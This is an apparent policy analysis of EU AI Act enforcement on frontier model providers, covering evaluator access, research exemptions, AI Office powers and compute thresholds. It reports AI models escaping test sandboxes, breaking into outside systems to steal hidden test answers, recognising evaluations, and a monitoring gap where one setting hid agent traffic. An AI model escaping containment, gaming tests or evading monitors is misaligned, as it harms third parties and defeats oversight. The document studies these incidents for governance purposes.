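Companies still largely decide how much access outside researchers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that researchers often had only black-box access, which means they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. Its examples of deeper access were government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom, and pilot projects with the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research.

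Outside evaluators have also had little time to test models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. A week is about a quarter of the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example, which the paper treats as a requirement. In a week, evaluators can do little beyond running tests they already have, and they cannot easily build a new test or repeat one that failed.

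When Apollo tested Sonnet 4.5, the model rarely deceived, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to full reports and transcripts of the developer's internal evaluations could help outside researchers tell whether test recognition explains the good behaviour.

They propose three levels of access, which they match to the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate":

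| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including reasoning traces and helpful-only versions | Basic information, at least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | More detail on test methods and settings, at least 20 business days | State of the art |
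| AL3 | Also full access to internal activations and gradients (signals used in training) | Full internal test reports, more than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, based on what companies had disclosed. Evaluators who had one week with a model did not get even the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for leading companies because they expect it to create few serious security risks, which existing technical and legal safeguards could probably contain. They call it the state of the art because companies have already offered several of its elements. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards and known weaknesses to help them attack those safeguards more effectively. Nobody outside the companies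 had yet piloted AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

In 2026, some outside evaluators worked inside a company with access similar to that of its employees, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For instance, changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so that the monitoring system no longer covered it. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with only an API connection would have been unlikely to find it.

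The second visit followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the models' behaviour. They found that one of the models' main motivations was to understand how the scoring software worked. But they could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

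These visits covered how companies use and control models internally, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the public or helpful-only version. Evaluators who see only the finished model can also miss how a problem developed. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training.

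The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement. These promises go deeper than Measure 3.5, but they are voluntary and the companies can withdraw them.

### Security, confidentiality and the shortage of evaluators

Companies have good reasons to be careful about access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it for a real cyberattack, and so could someone who broke into the evaluator's network. Even limited technical access can reveal trade secrets. The January paper on external access cites research in which people worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gave to possible next words. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

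Most of these risks have practical remedies. A company can keep the parameters on its own servers, record what evaluators do and give them accounts that expire. When evaluators work on its premises, it can supply their computers and check what leaves the building. The Code already requires background checks for contractors who might gain access to unreleased parameters, including evaluators. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an embedded evaluator may join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners in the United States.

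Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with publication. Evaluators inside a company may learn of unrelated plans or of complaints that staff have not raised with management. A court may also order them to hand over their findings, as happened with a report on a data breach at the American bank Capital One. If participation is voluntary, the companies that allow the closest scrutiny take on most of the legal and reputational risk. One remedy in the paper on embedded assessments is a clause that lets a company withdraw before evaluators publish. This might attract hesitant companies, but it would also let them suppress the most important findings. In an agreement under Measure 3.5, such a clause would conflict with the limit on blocking publication.

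Providers also doubted that there were enough qualified evaluators. In April 2025, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the German economics ministry a paper on the Code, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025), an entry in Germany's lobbying register. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that there were few expert assessors and no reliable criteria yet for judging their tests. It recommended that the Code encourage but not require outside evaluation, and noted that recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing.

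The argument from recital 114 is a sound reading of the Act, but a voluntary code can still ask for more. The concern about capacity was also reasonable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found little consensus a year later on how to conduct external assessments, what they should cover or how companies should disclose and act on the results. The final Code allows for the shortage of evaluators by excusing companies that have searched properly and found none. Making outside evaluation optional would have given testing organisations less reason to expand. Microsoft's position may also have softened, as its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had signalled general support for embedded assessments by September 2026.

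## The exemption for research before release and the first enforcement steps

The AI Office has powers that outside researchers lack, but it can use them only where the AI Act applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model still in development. The question began to matter in practice in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

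### The conflicting provisions

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* sets the scope of the Act and contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, this definition means that a model in testing is not yet a general-purpose AI model.

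Other provisions assume that a company is already managing risks at this stage.

| Provision | Treatment of work before release |
|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models developed and used only for scientific research |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models in research, development or prototyping out of the definition |
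| Recital 25 | Applies the exclusion to product-oriented research too, until release |
| Recital 97 | Starts the duties once the model is on the market |
| Article 52(1) | Requires a company to notify the Commission once it knows a model will pass the compute threshold |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Covers systemic risks from "development" as well as from release and use |
| Recital 114 | Expects evaluation before release and risk management over the whole lifecycle |
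| The Code, recital (a) and Measures 1.2 and 4.2 | Signatories assess risks throughout development and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

One way to reconcile most of these provisions is to apply the obligations only if the model is released. A company would then have no obligations for an experiment it abandons. If it released the model, it would have to show that it had assessed the risks, including any that arose during development, such as tampering with the training data. This reading gives the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b) a purpose while preserving the exemption in Article 2(8).

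The notification duty does not fit this solution because it can apply while a model is still in development. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also makes this point. The Commission's guidelines for providers also favour early coverage, since they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including the provider's later development work.

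But according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, research, development and prototyping before release "are not subject to this regulation". A company under investigation could quote this sentence in its defence, although neither an FAQ nor the guidelines would bind a court.

The Code is voluntary, so it cannot settle whether Article 55 applies to a model still in development. A signatory that broke Measure 4.2 by continuing to develop a model with unacceptable risks would breach the Act only if Article 55 already applied to that model.

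Article 2(8) limits its exclusion in two ways. Companies must still follow other EU law, such as data protection law, when they carry out the excluded activities. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model's accidental escape does not fit well in that category, because Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data.

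### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has entrusted its enforcement powers over general-purpose models to the AI Office. They run from a request for documents to a fine:

1. **Information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Its request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.
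2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Required measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties or to reduce a systemic risk.
4. **Market restriction (Article 93).** The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

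Information requests and, where necessary, access to models became mandatory only in August 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had said they would.

The AI Office does not have to go through every step. A company can be fined solely for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access for an evaluation.

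The Commission's power to compel safety measures is narrower. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission order compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the rules on EU representatives, but the wording of this power does not include Article 55. The Commission can require a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. A company can also offer its own mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter.

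The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response before deciding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

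Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, face the same enforcement powers and maximum fine as other providers. But the Commission focuses its monitoring of them on the Code and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It expects other providers to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, these providers may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

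### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for these reports based on the harm the model caused, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
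| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement, not the day of the harm. If a model attacks a hospital's network during an unattended test and nobody reads the logs for a month, the company may still meet it. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents, for example in media reports and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report them.

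Under Measure 9.2, the company's reports must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the company's response, and analyse the causes, including any safeguards that failed. Much of this evidence exists only if the company was already recording what its model did. In recital (j) of the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories accept that they cannot reconstruct such information afterwards, because they may have lost or overwritten it by the time they notice the incident. Under the same recital, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

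The Code covers hacking more explicitly than the Act, whose definition of serious incidents in Article 3(49) lists the other harms in the table but not cybersecurity breaches. A provider outside the Code could argue that a break-in was not a serious incident if it injured nobody, damaged no property and violated no rights. Signatories, by contrast, have accepted the five-day deadline for any serious breach.

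However, if the Act does not apply before release, it does not require a report on an incident that involves only an unreleased model. The Commission's Scientific Panel has told Virkkunen it is concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying Euronews's reporting.

### The 2026 incidents and the Commission's response

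In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reported that they did this to steal the hidden answers to their test.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents, Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them a real internet connection. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

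Experts cited in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* saw the OpenAI incident as an example of the risk of losing control over advanced AI. Loss of control and cyber offence are two of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so neither company could easily argue that this kind of harm was outside its risk assessment.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first information requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin five days later, she said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

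Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The companies have much less choice about what to disclose in response to the Office's requests, because an incomplete or misleading answer can now lead to a fine.

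On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that they could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the law.

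### Whether the Act covers an escape

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading, which Bot Mutiny also quotes. The official accepted part of Scannell's position, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

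Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of Article 2(8), which makes no exception for accidents. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplied a model to Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus also has a weakness, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow safety rules before anything escapes. On the official's account, the AI Office would not intervene at an AI laboratory until its containment had failed and someone in the EU had been affected.

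The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55(1)(b). A company that ran realistic hacking tests without considering that the model might escape arguably failed to assess a risk from development. Bloomberg's sources similarly described a possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Recital 114 supports this argument because it calls for companies to evaluate models before release, and it would be odd for the Act to require these tests but not cover the dangers they create. Scannell's side could answer that the Act only requires the company to have adequate results when it releases the model, and leaves the safety of the tests to other laws.

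The AI Office might be able to act against the companies without winning this argument, because both also have models on the market, to which the duties clearly apply. Measure 1.3 of the Code can require a signatory to reassess its Safety and Security Framework after a serious incident or near miss that probably indicates an unacceptable risk from at least one of its models. This applies even if the incident involved a similar model rather than the released one. If OpenAI's released models could exploit the same weakness in its test environment, the AI Office could ask what the company did about those models.

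The lawyers' objection also depends on the models not having reached the EU market at the time. But The Next Web described Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, Article 2(8) would no longer exclude tests on it.

OpenAI could also argue that a fine would punish it retroactively, because its models broke into Hugging Face before 2 August. The duties already applied at that point, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found failures that continued after 2 August, such as weak containment that OpenAI had not fixed.

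### Models that companies use only internally

Companies often use their best models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a company could in principle never release a model at all. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research examines whether the Act covers this practice. The question matters most when models help build their successors. Pistillo cites OpenAI's plan to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI has since said it met that goal.

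The wording of the Act seems to exclude these models. Article 2(1)(a) covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

Pistillo's main counterargument is that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, which make it part of an AI system. The company puts that system into service when staff start using it. Under recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into a system that it puts into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act could cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most powerful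 general model.

This argument relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override an article. Recital 97 also contains an exception that Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties do not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal work that does not affect people's rights and is not essential to any product or service it offers others. A tool that summarises meetings would probably qualify. An agent that writes most of the code for a commercial product might be essential to that product, so the exception might not cover it.

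The Commission's guidelines list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market, which gives Pistillo some support. But Pistillo leaves open what use "in the Union" means for an internal model. The argument is much weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use the model than if the company also gives it to staff in Dublin.

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the difficulty by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's Code refers to internal use only indirectly. A Model Report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. However, the report is due only when the company places the model on the market.

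The table compares the release-only reading, the Commission official's reading and Pistillo's.

| Does the Act apply if... | Only release counts | An escape with effects in the EU also counts | Internal use also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a company tests an unreleased model in a closed environment? | No | No | No |
| that model escapes and breaks into a European company's systems? | No | Yes | Only if the company had already put it into internal use |
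| staff in the EU use an unreleased model to build a commercial product? | No | No | Probably |
| researchers build a model solely to study deception? | No | Unclear if it escapes | No |

### Consequences for safety research

If the Act's requirements apply only once a model is released, researchers have the most freedom. A company can train a deliberately deceptive model and study it without meeting those requirements. But it can also use its most capable model internally for years without any duty under the Act to evaluate it, protect it from theft or report what goes wrong.

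The official's reading would leave most research unaffected and give companies a reason to contain their tests properly, but it could also discourage useful research. OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, and the Code calls for realistic, open-ended evaluations. A company worried about fines might give its models fewer tools during tests and learn less about what they can do. It might also disclose less, although both OpenAI and Anthropic made their incidents public. The Commission could reduce these effects by penalising poor containment or late reporting, and by lowering fines for companies that disclose incidents promptly.

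On Pistillo's reading, the effect depends on whether the research counts as scientific under Article 2(6) or as product-oriented. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or full-scale production. He derives two criteria from this distinction, the research's scale and purpose.

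By these criteria, model organisms would usually be exempt, and so would models that researchers train to study how neural networks work internally. For example, OpenAI trained small models with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their computations easier to follow. But training methods that fix vulnerabilities in a company's current products would count as product-oriented, even though their purpose is safety. A company that used an internal model for this work could not rely on Article 2(6).

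Neither criterion works well in borderline cases. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, so scale alone is weak evidence of whether a project is scientific. Purpose is also hard to establish, because a company may use a discovery about how models work to train its next product. Pistillo also leaves open how to treat a general-purpose model that researchers build into a system made only for science. This is common in safety research, since a team that wants to know whether a flagship model would deceive its users has to study that model or one close to it.

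Universities and nonprofits face less legal risk before they release their models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the exemptions must meet the same requirements as companies such as Google or Anthropic, wherever they are based. Publishing a model so that others can check the results could take a group outside the exemptions if the release counts as commercial activity, and under EU product law even nonprofits can engage in commercial activity. The maximum fine of EUR 35 million mentioned in the paper applies to banned uses of AI, while providers of general-purpose models face the lower limits in Article 101. A group that published a small model under a free licence would usually qualify for the open-source exception.

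## How far the rules serve the Act's aims

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems. Signing therefore does not guarantee safe testing, but a few incidents are weak evidence about the rules' wider effects. The Act aims to protect people, keep the single market working and support innovation, and the evidence differs for each aim.

### Protection

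*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the written commitments in safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. They could improve more in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% against a median of 20%, than in risk analysis, where it would have scored 39% against a median of 17%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be developed.

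SaferAI did not score the frameworks against the Code, but several of the weaknesses it found concern matters that the Code addresses.

| Weakness in the frameworks | Corresponding part of the Code |
|---|---|
| Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (Measure 3.2) |
| Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate | Justified acceptance criteria, with measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks (Measure 4.1) |
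| The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit | Four separate risk responsibilities, with a risk officer and internal audit as suggested holders (Measure 8.1) |
| Some companies weakened commitments without a clear justification | A changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed (Measure 1.3) |

Signatories that follow the Code should now do better on these points, but outsiders can only partly check this because they see summaries at most. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compare the Code's measures with the public frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Neither lists a framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

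An earlier study, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the documents of more than a dozen companies for passages matching the Code's third draft. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The study is explicitly not a test of compliance, and a relevant passage may be only a vague promise. Still, it suggests that much of the Code was feasible, because some companies already described similar practices, and that the Code requires less change from the leading companies than its length implies. The Code's main benefits may be to bring other companies up to the leaders' level and to make it harder for the leaders to abandon their promises.

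None of these studies can show how much harm the rules have prevented. They assess documents, and a company can ignore a good framework or manage risks well without documenting much. Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's study, yet its models later broke into outside systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Emmerson and colleagues came closer to measuring safety by testing 18 models directly, but benchmark scores do not measure real-world harm either.

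Even if companies clearly became more careful, it would be hard to show that the Act was the reason. The same companies had made voluntary commitments in 2024, and California now requires large developers to publish frameworks. Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office may eventually provide better evidence, although a rise in reports could mean more harm or more honest reporting.

### Signatories and the single market

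The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

Meta and xAI explained their decisions in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach.

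Although Meta did not sign the Code, it must still meet the Act's requirements for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, and show by other means how it does so. That may be harder than following the Code, since non-signatories can expect more questions from the AI Office. But Meta avoids commitments found only in the Code, such as giving outside evaluators free access after release and promising not to retaliate against them.

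The Code probably affects safety somewhat less than the number of signatures suggests. Many of the 21 companies are small or specialised and probably have no model above the 10^25 threshold. Signing the Safety and Security chapter places no burden on them until they train one.

The rules do more for the single market, because they give all providers the same duties and one main supervisor instead of leaving each member state to write and enforce its own rules. The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. A developer can therefore prepare one set of evidence for the whole EU.

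A product can fall under more than one law. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. OpenAI must therefore assess the service's risks under that act and the underlying models' risks under the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, argues that neither law can replace the other. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments, which would also spare companies some duplicate work.

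Open-weight models are a harder problem for fair competition. In July 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which developers ranked above leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on a blind coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). If Moonshot offers such a model in the EU, Article 55 applies to Moonshot as it does to OpenAI. But the Commission cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, so its strongest sanction short of a fine would have little effect.

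### The cost of compliance

The technology industry argued in spring 2025 that the Code would slow innovation. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on the trade association CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, said that the third draft added duties with no basis in the Act. It objected to compulsory outside assessments, detailed instructions for setting up evaluation teams, and requirements for models in development that might never reach the market. It warned that signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that refused to sign.

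The final Code kept all three in some form, though it added exceptions to outside evaluation. The warning about a disadvantage is only partly convincing, because non-signatories face the same duties under the Act. It is more convincing for measures that go beyond what Article 55 clearly requires, because a company that stays outside the Code can decline these and accept the risk that the AI Office will object.

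Detailed rules can also take safety researchers away from research. The people best able to design a test for sandbagging are often also the ones who must document existing tests, update the Model Report and answer the regulator. This concern applies more to reporting than to evaluation, since thorough testing is itself useful safety research. The Code limits duplication to some extent. Under recital (c) in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk, and signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Recital (e) suggests sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure to save effort.

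Neither the industry's post nor the drafters' statement on the final text includes an estimate of compliance costs. As a rough estimate, a company that employed 50 people full time to meet the Code's requirements, at $400,000 each per year, would spend $20 million a year before computing costs. That is about a quarter of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 and a tenth of the nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Those are sizeable shares, but both models date from 2023, and a leading developer spends far more each year on staff, research and computing than one such training run costs.

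The Code also adds less than the total cost of compliance, because companies would do much of this testing anyway, as their own frameworks and published evaluations indicate, and some of the 50 people would already work there. The argument that compliance is cheap relative to training budgets is therefore probably right for the largest developers. It is less convincing for a start-up that trains one large model and has to build a risk team from nothing. Smaller companies benefit from lighter reporting rules, but they still have to do the evaluations.

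### The compute threshold

Defenders also point out that the rules burden very few companies. The drafters had assumed about 5 to 15 providers, but in their July 2025 statement they doubted that the number would stay that low.

The threshold is fixed, while hardware is getting cheaper and training runs are growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. The number of companies will grow more slowly, because one provider may have a dozen such models. But each model that does not qualify for the lighter "similarly safe" rules needs its own full assessment, so providers and the AI Office will both have more work.

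The drafters proposed four remedies: updating the compute threshold, giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, adding criteria based on capabilities, and announcing that enforcement will focus on risks specific to frontier models. The Commission has studied the problem but has not changed the threshold. In October 2025 its research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on regulating general-purpose models, including work on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis's *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

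Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The amendments of July 2026 did not change it.

Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations, would relieve many companies, but it could also remove the presumption from some of the models the Act most needs to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these include some that advanced the frontier. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it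 would have to justify each decision, whereas the presumption now puts the burden of justification on the provider.

Compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training once accounted for 90–99% of the computation, and that more pre-training compute consistently produced stronger models. Developers now also gain a great deal from other methods, including training on synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The EU's count is broader than the American one that Epoch AI criticises because it includes the generation of synthetic data, but no count of operations can measure how well a company uses them.

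A measure of capability would be closer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, but it also has problems. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies use it to set common limits on their progress until they can better understand and monitor their models. As a legal threshold, it would have a serious gap because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

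The current rules also miss some specialised models. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. The estimate for each step is subjective, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the real danger.

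ESM3's training took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission could still designate it if it counted as general-purpose, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act even mention biological sequences. But ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, and the Commission's guidelines normally require a general-purpose model to produce language, so changing the compute threshold would not solve this.

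The best solution would probably combine a higher threshold with capability tests and quick decisions on individual models. According to LexisNexis, however, the Commission's February note listed the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised". Reviewing only the threshold could make the rules cheaper without making them better at finding dangerous models.

### The AI Office's capacity

The number of regulated models also determines how many people the AI Office needs. The drafters called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the enforcement powers began. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* put the figure at about 40 in September.

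The unit's 36 staff can give 5 to 15 providers some individual attention, with two to seven people for each. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right and the unit does not grow, it will have one person for every three to eight models. The Commission can hire outside experts to help with evaluations, but its own staff still have to choose them, check their work and defend any decision in court.

Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The drafters worried as much about the quality of staff as the number. They saw the UK AI Security Institute as a model because it pays technical staff far more than usual government rates, hires quickly and looks for candidates in California. They also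 wanted a foresight unit, since the staff they had met were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments in frontier AI.

The Office has nevertheless acted quickly with the staff it has. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

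The Office depends on the companies to answer questions of this kind. Before August, it and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and the Commission promised a plan for structured access. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in "from a corporate blog". In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other organisations observe that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Verifying computing power also matters for the threshold, since a provider calculates for itself whether its model has passed 10^25.

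More staff would help most with verification. A small team can read fifteen Model Reports and notice that one is evasive. But the team has to rerun tests on the model to find out whether a carefully written report is wrong, which takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work for each serious risk.

### Updating the Code

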